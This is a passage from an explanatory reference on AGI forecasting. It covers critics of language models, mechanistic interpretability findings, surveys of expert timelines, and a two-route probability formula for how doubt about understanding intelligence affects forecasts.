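Some prominent researchers don't think these trends lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that systems trained mainly on text don't learn enough about the physical world, and he wants to train networks to predict what will happen in it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). Marcus has argued for years that neural networks reason unreliably and that developers should combine them with explicit symbols and rules.

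LeCun objects to the kind of system people are training, not to training itself. If he is right, the present trend will level off, but another trained system could still reach AGI before anyone has a theory of intelligence. Marcus's view is a greater challenge to building AGI without a theory, because somebody would have to work out which rules to build in. Sutton also criticized language models in a 2025 interview, saying that they imitate people and don't learn from the results of their own actions.

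The steady rise in scores and the progress on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games make a sudden halt less likely, but they can't show that the remaining abilities will arrive in the same way. Scores are also less persuasive to people who, like van Rooij and colleagues, regard today's systems as "decoys". Looking inside the systems to find out how they get their answers addresses that worry more directly.

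### Do the builders understand what they built?

Developers can inspect every connection in a trained network, but they usually can't say what method it uses to answer a question. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the field's researchers to naturalists studying something that grew.

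Small networks have given up some of their methods. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. Nobody had told it how. The researchers found that it turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The network first memorised its training examples and learned this method later. Its designers wouldn't have thought of doing addition that way, but anyone who remembers the identity can follow the method.

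Large language models are much harder to understand. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models answered a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another determined that it must end in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

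The Texas experiment is good evidence because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the effect they expected. The sum example shows that a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, so developers can't rely on asking the model how it reached an answer. But the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out much of what the network was doing.

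Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose calling an explanation of a network faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match what happens at each layer. An explanation can predict the network's answers and still be wrong about how the network reaches them, as a description of carrying the one predicts "95".

They also state the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms a network uses to generalise to cases it has not seen before. The conjecture doesn't cover memorised facts, such as the phone number of a pizzeria in Turin, because there is nothing to understand about them beyond the facts themselves.

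One reason to expect the conjecture to be at least partly true is that a network can't generalise from pure noise. If it succeeds on new cases, it must have picked up some regularity, and a regularity always allows a shorter description than a list of cases. A formula for a pendulum's swing, for instance, can replace a long table of its positions. But a shorter description isn't necessarily easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves give the example of a compressed computer file. A description could also be much shorter than the training data and still be too long for anyone to read.

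They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the conjecture is true. That explains why researchers in the field would adopt the conjecture, but it isn't evidence for it. Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful about language models in particular. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that the machinery behind one behaviour may be spread over a thousand places in a model, each contributing for a different accidental reason. They think such a model might remain unexplained for decades even if intelligence has clear principles.

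AI developers understand the training process well and a few small networks almost completely, but they understand only parts of large models. Each generation of models has still been more capable than the last.

### AI systems as scientists of the brain

According to the argument from accessibility, people will understand the brain first and build AGI afterwards. But training could produce AGI first, and AI systems could then do much of the work of explaining the brain.

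AI systems already do some neuroscience work, such as tracing neurons in brain scans. Most of the cost of mapping a mouse's brain would come from correcting the software's mistakes by hand. Software that made far fewer mistakes would therefore eliminate most of the cost, and it wouldn't have to be anything like an AGI.

Researchers can also test new methods of neuroscience on trained networks that recognise objects or hold conversations, and then try the successful ones on brains. Jonas and Kording did something similar when they tried the field's methods on a chip. A network may suggest how a brain does the same task, as the model of the fly's visual system did, but researchers would still need to check the suggestion against real neurons.

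Better analysis can't supply missing measurements. An AI scientist would still have to wait for microscopes to image thin slices of brain, and scattered light would still limit imaging in living tissue. It might design faster microscopes or find experiments that need less data, but somebody would have to build the instruments and run the experiments. Brain science would probably speed up less than mathematics, where an AI system can do nearly all the work on a computer.

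In Cotra's 2022 scenario, AI systems automate AI research first and the other sciences later. If events follow that order, a finished science of the brain will come too late to help anyone build AGI. An AI system that could finish that science without human help would already be doing some of the hardest intellectual work there is, so AGI, or something close to it, would have come first.

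## How doubt about accessibility changes a forecast

Doubting that people will ever understand intelligence should change the forecast of someone who thinks AGI requires a theory of intelligence, but it matters little to someone who expects training to produce AGI first. Most published forecasts don't separate this doubt from the other reasons AGI might not arrive, so estimating its effect takes some arithmetic.

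*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts made by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in April and May 2026. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. The experts' median answer was 80 per cent. Panellists also estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave the same 80 per cent and a median year of 2047.

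### What the answers imply for 2050

The year 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The same multiplication gives 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065. If the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50 per cent in about 2057. A headline saying that experts give AGI an even chance by 2050 would therefore put the date about seven years too early.

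The 40 per cent is approximate, because the panellist with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Jack | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Kofi | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

The first two medians match the real panel's, but the median probability for 2050 is 16 per cent, not 40. It would be 40 if Ines and Jack swapped their answers in the second column. The real panel is probably closer to the swapped version, since people who expect AGI soon are usually more confident that it will ever come.

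A median can also fail to reflect the views of a sceptical minority. If a fifth of a panel were certain that AGI is impossible and the rest were certain that it will exist by 2100, the median probability of AGI by 2100 would be 100 per cent, while the mean would be 80 per cent.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a strong effect of this kind in a 2023 survey by AI Impacts. Averaging the respondents' probabilities gives a 50 per cent chance that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2110, but the average doesn't reach 80 per cent until 2843. Most respondents' probabilities are close to 100 per cent by 2500, but a sceptical minority holds the average down.

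### What the other 20 per cent contains

The remaining 20 per cent covers every way the panel might not agree that AGI exists before 2100, so it is not the probability that intelligence is inaccessible.

AGI could arrive after 2100. The panel's answers put about 20 percentage points of probability on arrival between 2065 and 2100, and some probability of a later arrival probably remains. Governments could also ban the research, or a war could destroy the factories that make the chips. As the institute reports the question, panellists didn't have to assume that research would continue.

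The definition of AGI is demanding too. The system has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. It also has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that outperformed nearly every lawyer and accountant but was a mediocre food writer might not qualify, and one that a government kept secret would not. A footnote in the same report defines AGI differently, as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

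Researchers disagree about whether AGI exists even when they use the same definition. The news site Cybernews polled 103 of them in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Of those, 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed and 3.9 per cent (four people) thought nobody could achieve it. A poll this small is only weak evidence about researchers in general.

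Predicting what a panel will say is different from predicting AGI. A panellist who expected colleagues to be easily impressed could give a higher probability than they would give to AGI itself. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected to the framing of an earlier question for a similar reason, and the institute revised its report.

We can still calculate the most that doubt about accessibility could affect this forecast. Suppose the entire 20 per cent came from a fear that some barrier blocks every route to AGI. If someone proved no such barrier exists, the probability of AGI by 2050 would rise from 40 to 50 per cent, and the median date would move from about 2057 to 2050. If the fear accounted for only 5 of the 20 points, the proof would raise the probability of AGI by 2050 from 40 to about 42 per cent.

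### How surveys record "never"

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They received 170 responses. Respondents named the years by which its probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, or ticked a box marked "never". They had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so wars and similar disasters were not reasons to tick "never".

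Asked when the chance of such a machine existing would reach 10 per cent, two people (1.2 per cent) ticked "never". For a 50 per cent chance, 4.1 per cent ticked "never", and for a 90 per cent chance, 16.5 per cent did. So about one respondent in six saw at least a 10 per cent chance that such a machine will never exist, but hardly anyone was close to certain of it.

Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. Their median year for a 90 per cent chance, 2075, is therefore the median among people who thought the probability would get that high. Counting the other 28 people would have made the median later.

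AI Impacts handled "never" differently in its 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that when someone wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, the answer was recorded as 100 million years. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. This type of curve always approaches a probability of 100 per cent eventually, so it can't represent the view of someone who thinks there is a 15 per cent chance of permanent failure.

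The fitted curves could also remove nearly all of a respondent's doubt. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, while the curve fitted to that person's answers gave 99.98 per cent. He also found that better-fitting curves made little difference to the average of everyone's answers.

Very few people wrote "never" in that survey. Adamczewski reports that the mean wait for a 90 per cent chance of machines doing every task was 457,000 years. Each "never" counts as 100 million years, so no more than about one respondent in 220 can have written it. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, one in six ticked the "never" box. The two surveys took place a decade apart and had different respondents and definitions, but part of the difference may be that people are more likely to choose "never" when a survey offers it.

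AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results as a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and of machines doing every occupation by 2098. The 2023 survey had a similar gap, between 2047 and 2116. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain it, but they noted that respondents were told to assume that science would continue undisrupted only in the question about tasks. The later dates may therefore partly reflect fear of disruption, which has nothing to do with whether intelligence is accessible to science.

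Other surveys have made "never" one of a few multiple-choice answers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a survey that Oren Etzioni sent to 193 fellows of an AI association in 2016. Respondents chose whether superintelligence would arrive within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, or never. They could not report, for example, a 15 per cent chance of "never".

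A poll at a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop came closest to separating views about understanding intelligence from views about building it. Müller and Bostrom report that 21 per cent of those who answered thought people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and 14 per cent thought the same about its architecture. But 41 per cent thought machines would never simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Some of them may have been thinking of feelings or consciousness. If they weren't, many of them thought that even a sufficient understanding of the brain wouldn't lead to a machine with all its abilities.

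### A formula with two routes

None of these surveys shows how far a doubt about understanding should lower a forecast. The following formula, which is this reference's own illustration, makes the effect easier to see:

P = c × [1 − (1 − aU)(1 − L)]

P is the probability of AGI by a given year. U is the chance that the understanding route succeeds by then if intelligence is accessible, and a is the chance that intelligence is accessible. L is the chance that the training route succeeds by then if nothing blocks both routes, and c is the chance that nothing blocks both.

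The understanding route succeeds with probability aU, so its chance of failure is 1 − aU. Multiplying that by 1 − L, the other route's chance of failure, gives the chance that both fail. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. The formula leaves out the copying route, which would need a factor for its own chance of failure.

The table shows what happens when U is 0.5.

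| Chance that training succeeds (L) | a = 0.95, c = 1 | a = 0.5, c = 1 | a = 0.95, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | 25% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 47.5% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 70% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92.5% | 85% |

If AGI depends entirely on understanding intelligence, cutting a, the probability that intelligence is accessible to science, from 0.95 to 0.5 lowers the forecast from 47.5 to 25 per cent. If training has a 60 per cent chance of success (L = 0.6), the same cut lowers the forecast only from 79 to 70 per cent. Accessibility matters only if training fails, so the effect of doubting it is proportional to 1 − L.

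By contrast, doubt that lowers c from 1 to 0.9 always reduces the forecast by a tenth of its value. When L is 0.6, the forecast falls from 79 to 71 per cent, nearly as much as it falls when a is cut almost in half.

We can also use the formula to calculate the effect on dates. Suppose that, in each year without an earlier success, training has a 4 per cent chance of succeeding and the understanding route has a 1 per cent chance if intelligence is accessible. With c at 1, P reaches 50 per cent after 13.8 years when a is 0.95 and after 15.2 years when a is 0.5. Without the training route, P would take about 74 years to reach 50 per cent when a is 0.95. When a is 0.5, P would approach 50 per cent but never reach it, because there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody can find the theory this route needs.

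### When the routes aren't independent

The formula multiplies the two chances of failure, which is correct only if the two routes are independent. Humphries's multiplication had the same weakness. Multiplying a by U doesn't require independence, because U is already the chance of success if intelligence is accessible.

The routes probably tend to succeed or fail together, because both need fast computers, money and able researchers. Trained systems could also help scientists work out a theory, either by doing the research or by giving them a working intelligence to study. In the extreme case, the understanding route would succeed only if training did too. P would then be 60 per cent when L is 0.6, and cutting a from 0.95 to 0.5 would not change it.

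The routes also compete for people. Companies hire some who might otherwise have worked on theories of the mind, and some of them might go back if training stalled. At the opposite extreme, where the two routes fail together as rarely as possible given their separate chances of failure, P would be 100 per cent when a is 0.95 and 85 per cent when a is 0.5. The shared needs seem to matter more than the competition, so the nine-point drop in the table is probably a little too large.

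A treaty that stopped all AI research, or a war that ended it, would block both routes, so c should account for these events. A forecaster who has already lowered U and L to allow for a war shouldn't lower c for it as well.

### Which number each argument changes

To use the formula, a forecaster has to decide what each argument for impossibility would block if it were right.

| Argument | What it lowers | Reason |
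|---|---|---|
| McGinn's cognitive closure, applied to intelligence | a | People would lack the concepts for a theory, but a training method doesn't need them. |
| Intelligence has no compact account | a | A designer would have no simple principles to start from, but a trained network can pick up any number of special-purpose tricks. |
| Nobody can record what matters in a living brain | a | A theory may depend on those recordings, but developers can train a system without them. |
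| Lucas and Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem | c | If AGI needs an ability that isn't computable, no program for an ordinary computer can have it, whether people write the program or train it. |
| Landgrebe and Smith's argument about complex systems | c | They claim that no mathematical model can match human intelligence, and every program is a mathematical model. |
| Van Rooij and colleagues' proof about learning from data | L alone | The proof concerns finding a program from examples of behaviour, and someone with a complete theory could write the program directly. |

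Du Bois-Reymond's claim about sensation isn't in the table because it concerns consciousness, not intelligence. Paul Allen's complexity brake isn't there either, because slow progress lowers *U* for any given year but leaves *a* unchanged.

Penrose's argument is harder to place than the table suggests. It lowers c for a forecast about ordinary computers, but less for a forecast that also allows machines built on the new physics he hopes for. If AGI doesn't need the uncomputable ability, the argument doesn't lower c at all.

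Suppose a forecaster starts with a forecast of 79 per cent, with a at 0.95, U at 0.5, L at 0.6 and c at 1, and then gives one of these arguments a 10 per cent chance of being right. If the argument is McGinn's, a falls by a tenth and the forecast drops to 77 per cent. If it is van Rooij and colleagues' proof, L falls by a tenth and the forecast drops to 76 per cent. If it is Landgrebe and Smith's, c falls to 0.9 and the forecast drops to 71 per cent.

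A forecaster who became certain of one of these arguments would see a much bigger difference. If they were certain of McGinn's argument, the forecast would be 60 per cent, since training could still succeed. It would be 47.5 per cent if they were certain of the proof, and zero if they were certain that Landgrebe and Smith were right.
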